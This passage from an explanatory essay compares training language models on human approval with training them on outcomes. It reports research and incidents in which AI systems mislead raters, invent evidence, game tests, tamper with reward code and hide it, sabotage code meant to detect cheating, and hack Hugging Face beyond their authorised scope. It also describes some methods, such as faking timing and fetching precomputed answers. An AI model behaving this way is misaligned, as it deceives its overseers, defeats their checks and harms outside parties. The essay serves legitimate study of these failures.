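In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it made up plausible statistics, picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and argued consistently for one side, where before it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In the programming task, the trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on tests. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater tried, but after training they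 could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, didn't compare raters of different ability, and asked raters only to judge right or wrong. The programming result also depends on ten people and on a reward that didn't come from humans.

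### What the model and its judge could see

The reading experiments also had a more serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither the model nor the reward model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. The code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

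If the model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, training can improve little except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the same newer model and prompts but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read.

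According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design, since real raters can't read long documents in full either. That is fair about raters, but their paper doesn't mention the missing information and presents the training as standard, even though a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would let it read the story.

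The critique removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary training on ratings makes models misleading, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The critics reran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the study with people. They also measured accuracy, not how convincing the wrong answers were. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at arguing for its wrong answers. The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers, and their judgements are good evidence of what happens when training rewards persuasive answers and includes no way to check them. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

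### Raters who see part of what happened

Outside the laboratory, raters often have less information than the model. A chatbot that searches the web, for example, reads pages that its user never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training on ratings does in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief B about what might lie behind the observation, and judges by the expected value under that belief:

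G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened. If raters choose between two cases according to the Bradley-Terry formula, then with unlimited data training maximises the average of G_obs, which is how good things look, instead of the average of G.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5, or −7 if the user doesn't find out. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The user therefore gives an empty log an expected value of −0.7.

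| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 4.65 |

Training favours the assistant that hides its errors, though it is the worse of the two. This can happen even when the user isn't naive, because showing errors earns a higher rating only if the user thinks more than five in seven empty logs (71%) hide a failure.

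Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must have more overestimation error on average than the truly best policy, less underestimation error, or both. They define overestimation error as max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimation error as max(0, G − G_obs), where G is the true value and G_obs is the apparent value. The average apparent value minus the average true value therefore equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower.

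The paper calls the first result "deceptive inflation". In the example, average overestimation rises from 0 to 3.15. The second is "overjustification", in which the system pays a real cost to make its good work visible, for example by cluttering the log with needless detail. Neither requires any intention to deceive. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

The argument applies to single answers as well as long tasks. If each answer is either right or wrong and the rater is always certain, the average overestimation equals the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. Wen and colleagues measured something closely related.

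A developer who knew what raters believe about the things they can't see could account for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that the ratings would then sometimes be enough to recover the true values, up to a constant. In other cases, no number of ratings would be enough, because situations with very different values lead to the same choices. Knowing raters' beliefs that precisely would also be difficult.

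### Asking again after the purchase

Another approach is to delay the rating until the hidden facts come out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings go wrong because they depend on the rater's prediction of what will follow, which the answer can distort. They simulate the consequences before asking for the rating.

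In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. The researchers score the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

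Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 therefore scores 0.8. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers and raters and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

When the simulated raters judged the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that products had the feature the customer needed when they didn't. When the raters judged it only after finding out whether the purchase met the customer's need, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

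The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each person gave one rating after deciding what to buy and another after the buyers learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
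| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. A developer with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

These results show how badly immediate ratings can fail, but they don't establish how badly such ratings usually fail. No people took part in the training, and the set-up made it easy for the chatbot to please customers with false claims they couldn't check. The participants also shopped for a feature the researchers had assigned to them, using prepared answers. Where raters could check an answer against its source, InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3.

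Rating answers in hindsight makes up for the rater's poor foresight by making the reward depend on outcomes, even if only simulated ones. The MONA paper warns that this gives the system a reason to influence those outcomes.

Liang and colleagues have a partial answer. Their simulator can determine what a product is like without using the conversation, so a lie can't make the product itself turn out better. The chatbot can still influence what the customer does, but in this shop it gains only by steering the customer to a suitable product or away from an unsuitable one, which is what the customer wants.

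The protection fails when an outcome looks good but isn't, as with the pleasant experiences that followed harmful acts in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, or the rewarded decisions in MONA's loan experiment. Hindsight is therefore safer than foresight only when the developer has more reason to trust the outcome measure than the rater's predictions.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the choice. A rater who could look up the television's specifications would have caught the false claim about its screen without any simulated purchase. MONA allows such lookups because the specifications don't depend on anything that happens later.

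### Claims that stop following beliefs

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined chatbots from the same shopping experiments more closely, so their results aren't independent evidence. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They prepared 1,200 shopping scenarios in three versions. In one, the chatbot had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, it had information that the product lacked the feature, and in the third, it had no information either way. The table shows how often a chatbot based on Llama 3 told the customer that the product had the feature.

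| What the chatbot knew | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows unwarranted confidence most clearly. The chatbot expressed uncertainty in 62% of these cases before training and in only 10% after. The facts still had some influence on its answers after training, since it made the claim less often when it had information that the claim was false.

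To find out whether the chatbot had become confused, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and read off the probability it gave to each statement being true. They then calculated

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between these probabilities and what the chatbot told customers. An index near 1 means that its claims have little to do with its apparent beliefs. Training on ratings raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had not lost track of the truth so much as stopped reporting it.

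The index may overstate this, because it also rises when a model simply needs less confidence to assert a statement. If the probabilities a model assigns to statements are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its index is 0.13 when it asserts everything above 50% and 0.48 when it asserts everything above 10%. In both cases, the probabilities alone determine what the model asserts. A model with the 10% threshold would still give customers bad advice.

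*Machine Bullshit* also reports more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). All four became 27% to 58% more frequent in the shop but only 4% to 10% more frequent on two broader sets of prompts, so the large increases may be mostly specific to the shop. A language model labelled the responses, and the people who checked its labels hardly agreed with one another. Ratings can also make a model too cautious, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

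### Helping raters check

Raters can reward the right amount of confidence only if they can tell how much is justified, so researchers have looked for ways to help them check answers. A language model can split a task into smaller pieces, write tests for a program or criticise another model's answer, and two models can argue opposite sides in a debate. In some earlier debate research on the same kind of reading task, judges had a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story. Such a tool would have exposed the invented quotations in the reading experiment, but not the genuine ones that the model picked to mislead.

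An aid can help even if raters still make many mistakes. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a right answer and a convincing wrong one. If raters choose the right one 45% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 10 gives it only 12% of the time. If an aid raises the raters' figure to 55%, the policy gives the right answer 88% of the time. But the aid has to get raters to choose the right answer more often than not for every kind of error, because if it exposes only nine kinds out of ten, training will favour the tenth.

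The programming experiment shows that aids to raters can fail. Raters could run the code, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that they had time to write. Wen and colleagues complain that, with one exception, research on such aids rarely tests them on subtle and misleading errors.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions. On their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss flaws that training produces unintentionally.

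### One-step training or weak evaluation?

Most of the evidence suggests that the evaluation is at fault. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, still one answer at a time. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues also kept the horizon at one answer, and giving the model and its judge the full story made a large difference to accuracy. A longer horizon would not solve the problem that Lang and colleagues describe either, because someone who sees only the final log of a long task will be fooled by an assistant that hid an error ten steps earlier.

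Ratings in the hindsight experiment improved once raters knew what happened next, but the fact they had been missing, whether the television had an 8K screen, was already settled when the chatbot answered. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence against short-sighted approval than it appears. Other facts, such as whether a treatment will work for a particular patient, lie in the future. Raters can't check those when they give the rating, so in such cases one-step approval can only be as good as the rater's forecast.

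MONA also requires an overseer who can evaluate each step accurately, and a rater with three minutes to judge an argument about a 5,000-token story can't do that.

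## Whether one-step approval was safer, and whether it was enough

Better-informed raters could correct many of the faults that chatbots learned from ratings. They would not remove a more general worry about one-step approval, which is that the limit that makes it safe may also make it uncompetitive. The argument has three premises:

1. Training that reinforces only the steps an overseer approves of in advance is safer than training on results, because it gives a system no reason to learn plans that no overseer understands.
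2. The most valuable tasks are long, and doing them well takes steps that overseers would reject or couldn't judge.
3. Developers compete to offer the most capable systems, so they will train on results wherever that works better.

If all three premises are true, developers will give up one-step approval just as their systems become powerful enough to need it. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained their systems on outcomes as well as ratings, so there is now some evidence on each premise.

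### Cheating by agents trained on results

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, described many cases of cheating by AI models in its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of the examples involve o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When asked to write a fast program, for instance, o3 wrote one that fetched the answer the scoring software had already computed and tampered with the timing so that the program appeared to take almost no time.

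METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a set of harder research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one problem. METR thinks this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on the harder tasks, which made it easier to bypass.

o3 recognized that its cheating went against the user's intentions. METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan was in line with those intentions, and it answered no every time. Asking it not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. Each prompt was run only 20 times, so the difference is 16 runs against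 19, and the request may have had no effect.

A year later, in June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was unreliable because it depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

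| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable and warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded out-of-scope behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and points out that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. The account of what happened in training is mainly OpenAI's own, because the outside check was limited. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days,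 according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Were chatbots any safer?

No chatbot trained only on ratings is known to have done anything like this. But the chatbots of 2022 were much weaker and could only write text. They had no scoring software to tamper with and no network to explore, so their record is little evidence of what they would have done with the same opportunities.

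Chatbots readily gamed their training signal in the ways available to them. When a user doubted a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, while METR found a gaming rate of 0.7% for o3. These figures measure very different behaviour, but they make it hard to argue that one-step approval made gaming rare. The gaming consisted of single replies, which can harm the reader but can't break into another company's computers.

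The comparison also changes two things at once. Outcome-based training gives early steps credit for later rewards, and it usually replaces a person's judgement with an automatic score. Much of the cheating that METR found could come from the automatic score alone. A programmer who read o3's "fast" program would have rejected it, whatever the training horizon. And a model trained one answer at a time on automatic tests could learn to cheat the same way, because submitting a bad program that passes the tests takes only one step. The experiments on MONA separated the two changes by keeping the rewards fixed and varying only the horizon, but in small artificial settings.

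*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in ordinary models. It introduces eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants. In one, a customer service agent has to send each customer a link for rating its work, and it games the task if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, an email assistant can hide a message recommending that the user switch to a better assistant.

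They then compared four pairs of open models, in which the later model of each pair had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the three programming situations and 43% in the other five. Since most of this training used mathematics and programming problems, the increase in the other five situations suggests that gaming carries over to work quite unlike the training tasks.

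The pairs are not perfectly matched. Some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks, and a model that can't get far enough to cheat will look honest. Some of the later models also had further training with reward models, so more than one thing had changed. DeepSeek says it trained its reasoning model R1 from the base model behind its V3 chatbot, not from the finished chatbot, so that pair isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison. The study is still good evidence that training for reasoning, as developers actually do it, makes models more likely to game their tasks. We can't tell from it how much of the increase a shorter horizon would have prevented.

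Outcome-based training has a limited horizon too. It gives a step credit only for rewards within the same attempt at a task, so if an attempt lasts two hours, a scheme that pays off next month earns nothing. The safety advantage of one-step approval should therefore be modest while agents train on short tasks and grow as the tasks get longer. (As Richard Ngo argued, neither method limits how far ahead a model can think.)

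### Does gaming one step teach a model to game others?

MONA leaves single-step reward hacking to other methods, on the grounds that it is easier to detect and fix. That approach would be much less safe if learning to flatter its raters also made a model more willing to cheat in other ways.

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained an assistant on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the assistant access to the code that computed its reward, a situation that had not come up in training.

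The assistant changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. An assistant without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers later trained the first assistant to stop gaming the early tasks, it still tampered, but less often. Mixing in ordinary training for helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't prevent the tampering either.

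Gaming can spread from mild forms to serious ones, but in this experiment it did so in only 0.14% of attempts. The assistant had also learned to falsify records before it tampered with its reward, so the result doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. Ordinary training on ratings encourages gaming less than this series of tasks did, since raters reward correct and useful answers as well as agreeable ones.

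Quirks can also spread from one model to the next. MIRI describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train newer models. Several models ended up mentioning creatures too often. That was harmless, but flattery or false confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice.

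Gaming automatic tests led to a more serious case of spreading. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because they allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

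The researchers then tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. This made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Chat-like tests alone would not have revealed the remaining misalignment.

This result matters for the dilemma because many developers now train in roughly this way, rewarding results in some tasks and using human or AI approval in others. Approval of chat replies corrected only the behaviour it covered. The researchers had more success when they used a wider range of prompts for RLHF, so the failure seems to come from where they applied approval, not from approval itself. But covering long agentic tasks requires people who can judge their steps, which is the difficulty the dilemma starts from.

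Another remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently a model picks up other misbehaviour when it learns to do something it has reason to think is forbidden. This could explain why widespread sycophancy hasn't led chatbots to commit sabotage, since hardly any instructions forbid pleasing answers. This explanation is only a guess, and the experiment didn't test it.

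### Why developers began to train on results

In papers from 2024 and 2025, developers gave two main reasons for adding outcome-based training. They said it kept improving models for longer than a learned reward did, and that for some tasks only the results were easy to check.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, published in September 2024, introduced the reasoning model o1. Its performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o solved 12% on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each.

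DeepSeek explained its reward in much more detail in its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. An early version of the model received no examples of human reasoning. It earned reward for correct final answers and for using the required format, and its accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers decided against a learned reward model for this stage because they expected the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and because retraining it would take extra computing and complicate the process.

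DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. Labelling by people was too slow to scale, labelling by models was not good enough, and training a model to judge steps led to reward hacking. These are practical objections to one-step approval from a developer that wanted it to work, although DeepSeek was trying to judge fragments of a single answer, which are smaller than the steps considered in MONA.

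DeepSeek still made some use of approval, training the finished R1 partly on reward models of human preferences for helpfulness and safety. In the revised paper, the researchers say they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in 2022. Developers can train a model for much longer with a rule that checks its answers against the correct ones than with a prediction of what people will like before this problem appears.

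By MONA's definition, though, training of this kind is still one-step, because nothing responds to the model until it has given its answer. What changed was the source of the reward, from approval to a check of the answer. So the progress in mathematics doesn't show that one-step training had reached its limits. (Lindner told Filan that a chain of reasoning might nevertheless allow something like multi-step hacking, if writing odd things early on helped the model to score well at the end.)

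Long tasks are different because an agent has to respond to what it finds. In June 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described Kimi-Researcher, an agent that searches the web and runs programs to answer difficult questions, taking an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. The company said human demonstrations are hard to produce for such long tasks in changing environments, so it trained the agent mainly on whether its final answers were correct. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%.

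Having experts approve every step would have been expensive. If an agent works on a task for eight hours and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each hour of work, each attempt takes 80 minutes of expert time. Training on 100,000 attempts would take more than 130,000 expert hours, or about 65 people working full-time for a year. Automatic tests cost almost nothing by comparison. A model of the expert's judgement would reduce the cost, but the agent would then start learning to exploit the model's errors.

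Long tasks also reward persistence, which OpenAI considers crucial for solving complex tasks. But it found that its models often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked on a problem they couldn't solve. An overseer who checked in every hour could tell an agent to give up. Training only on success gives an agent no reason to stop, and a strong incentive to try dishonest methods if honest ones will never work.

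### Move 37

The usual example of what approval training would lose is move 37 from the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo was trained partly on whether it won its games. Farquhar and colleagues say that top players first thought the move was a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. They think it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to get such a move from MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

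Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that the move was so far beyond human judgement. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a mistake. Commentators called the move unusual but seemed to follow the idea once they had seen it. They didn't think it was a blunder, though they couldn't have said it was the best move. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated it low, but that a top professional of the time might have rated it highly.

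He thought some of the opening moves that Go programs have since discovered make better examples. A person sees such a move, thinks of an obvious reply, and learns only several moves later that the reply doesn't work. But he added that looking ahead about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200, is often enough to see why such a move is good. If so, an overseer with a little help could approve of many moves that look wrong at first sight.

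Playing out ten moves before approving one lets simulated results influence the approval, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against in general. This is less risky in Go. An overseer can still misjudge an unfinished position, but the rules define who has won a finished game, so a program trained on winning can earn its reward only by winning. For the same reason, move 37 is a misleading guide to other work. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be flawed, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or could exploit an error in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

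Whether such strategies are worth allowing depends on how many are discoveries and how much harm the others do. If nine in ten are discoveries that each bring 10 units of benefit and the tenth is a hack, allowing all of them is worthwhile on average as long as the hack does less than 90 units of harm. A Go program can at worst lose a game, but an agent with access to a company's bank account or computers could do far more harm with a single hack than nine good ideas would make up for.

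### How far judging can outrun doing

Lindner responds to the worry about capability by arguing that people are much better at judging than at inventing. He places one-step approval on a scale between imitation, which is safe but teaches a system to do only what people already do, and training on the results of whole tasks. His experience with students' research proposals makes him optimistic about how far one-step approval can take an agent, and he thinks better researchers than himself could take one further.

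He doesn't claim that approval training can match training on results. He told Filan that approval training wouldn't find some exceptionally good Go moves, and that training on results might produce a stronger system "if you're lucky" or the reward is well specified. He hopes for a system that is clearly better than people and can do things like automate AI alignment research, without most of the risk.

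Judging one proposal may be easier than inventing it, but a long task needs many judgements in a row. Suppose an unusual plan has ten steps, and the overseer has a 90% chance of rating each right step above a more conventional one. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An overseer who understands the plan as a whole will do better, since approving of the first step makes the next nine easier to accept. One who doesn't will probably do worse than 35%. So Lindner's argument works best when the agent can explain its plan at the start, which also gives it a chance to talk the overseer into a bad plan.

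Developers can reduce the number of judgements by making the steps longer. Lindner suggests letting an agent work on a research task for an hour, instead of a day, and then asking whether its approach is good. He would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. AI tools that help people judge an agent's work could make longer steps possible. The method therefore allows many step lengths between a single action and the whole task, though some tasks may not divide into parts that anyone could judge before the whole is finished.

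No one knows how much capability would be lost under each position. In the MONA experiments, short-sighted training lowered the measured reward but led the agent to write better programs. However, the rewards were deliberately flawed. Filan proposed a cleaner test. Researchers could train a Go program one move at a time, using position ratings from a program only as good as a strong amateur as the approval, and see how much stronger than its overseer the new program becomes. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it. He also said his own team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but had not managed to, partly because the language models of the time were poor agents and rarely tried strategies worth reinforcing.

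### What competition did

The adoption of RLHF counts against the dilemma. At least for short answers, ratings made chatbots both more useful and mostly better behaved, so companies adopted the safer method out of self-interest. Something similar could happen with agents, since a customer who pays for a working program gains nothing from one that passes the tests without working. METR notes that this gives developers a commercial reason to deal with reward hacking. But this pressure applies only to hacks that customers notice.

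Later developments are evidence for the dilemma. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release, developers who wanted models that could reason and carry out long tasks had added training on results. Most of them kept training on approval as well. But MONA's protection requires that *no* stage of training gives early steps credit for what they bring about later, so adding training on results to one-step approval can remove as much of this protection as replacing approval altogether. If a developer trains an assistant to be polite using ratings and then trains it on the results of long tasks, the assistant stays polite, but the second stage restores the incentive for multi-step hacking.

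In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, wrote that they did not recommend training the systems of the day with it, because the possible harm from those systems was limited. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and to correct the reward whenever they caught a system exploiting it. They wanted to study MONA early so that it would be ready for much more capable systems. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that developers had considered and rejected it.

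They make an exception when a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the hacks that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. METR gives the same warning, and in June 2026 it found some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because obvious misbehaviour suggests that the model hasn't learned to hide it.

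The advice to wait assumed that developers would detect and correct hacks before they did serious damage. The events of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. OpenAI says it had corrected the vast majority of the hacks it observed, but it still misses some as its training tasks become more complex. It identified new kinds of gaming in its training only when it reviewed the records after the attack on Hugging Face. This weakens the case for leaving one-step approval to later systems, though it doesn't show that the method would have prevented the attack.

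The competition premise is harder to test, because no one has measured how much a developer would lose by training agents on approval of each hour's work. Fewer hacks and embarrassing incidents might make up for a small loss, as helpfulness did with RLHF. But if the loss were large, a developer that accepted it alone would fall behind its rivals, so one-step approval for long tasks would probably need an agreement among developers or a rule for all of them.
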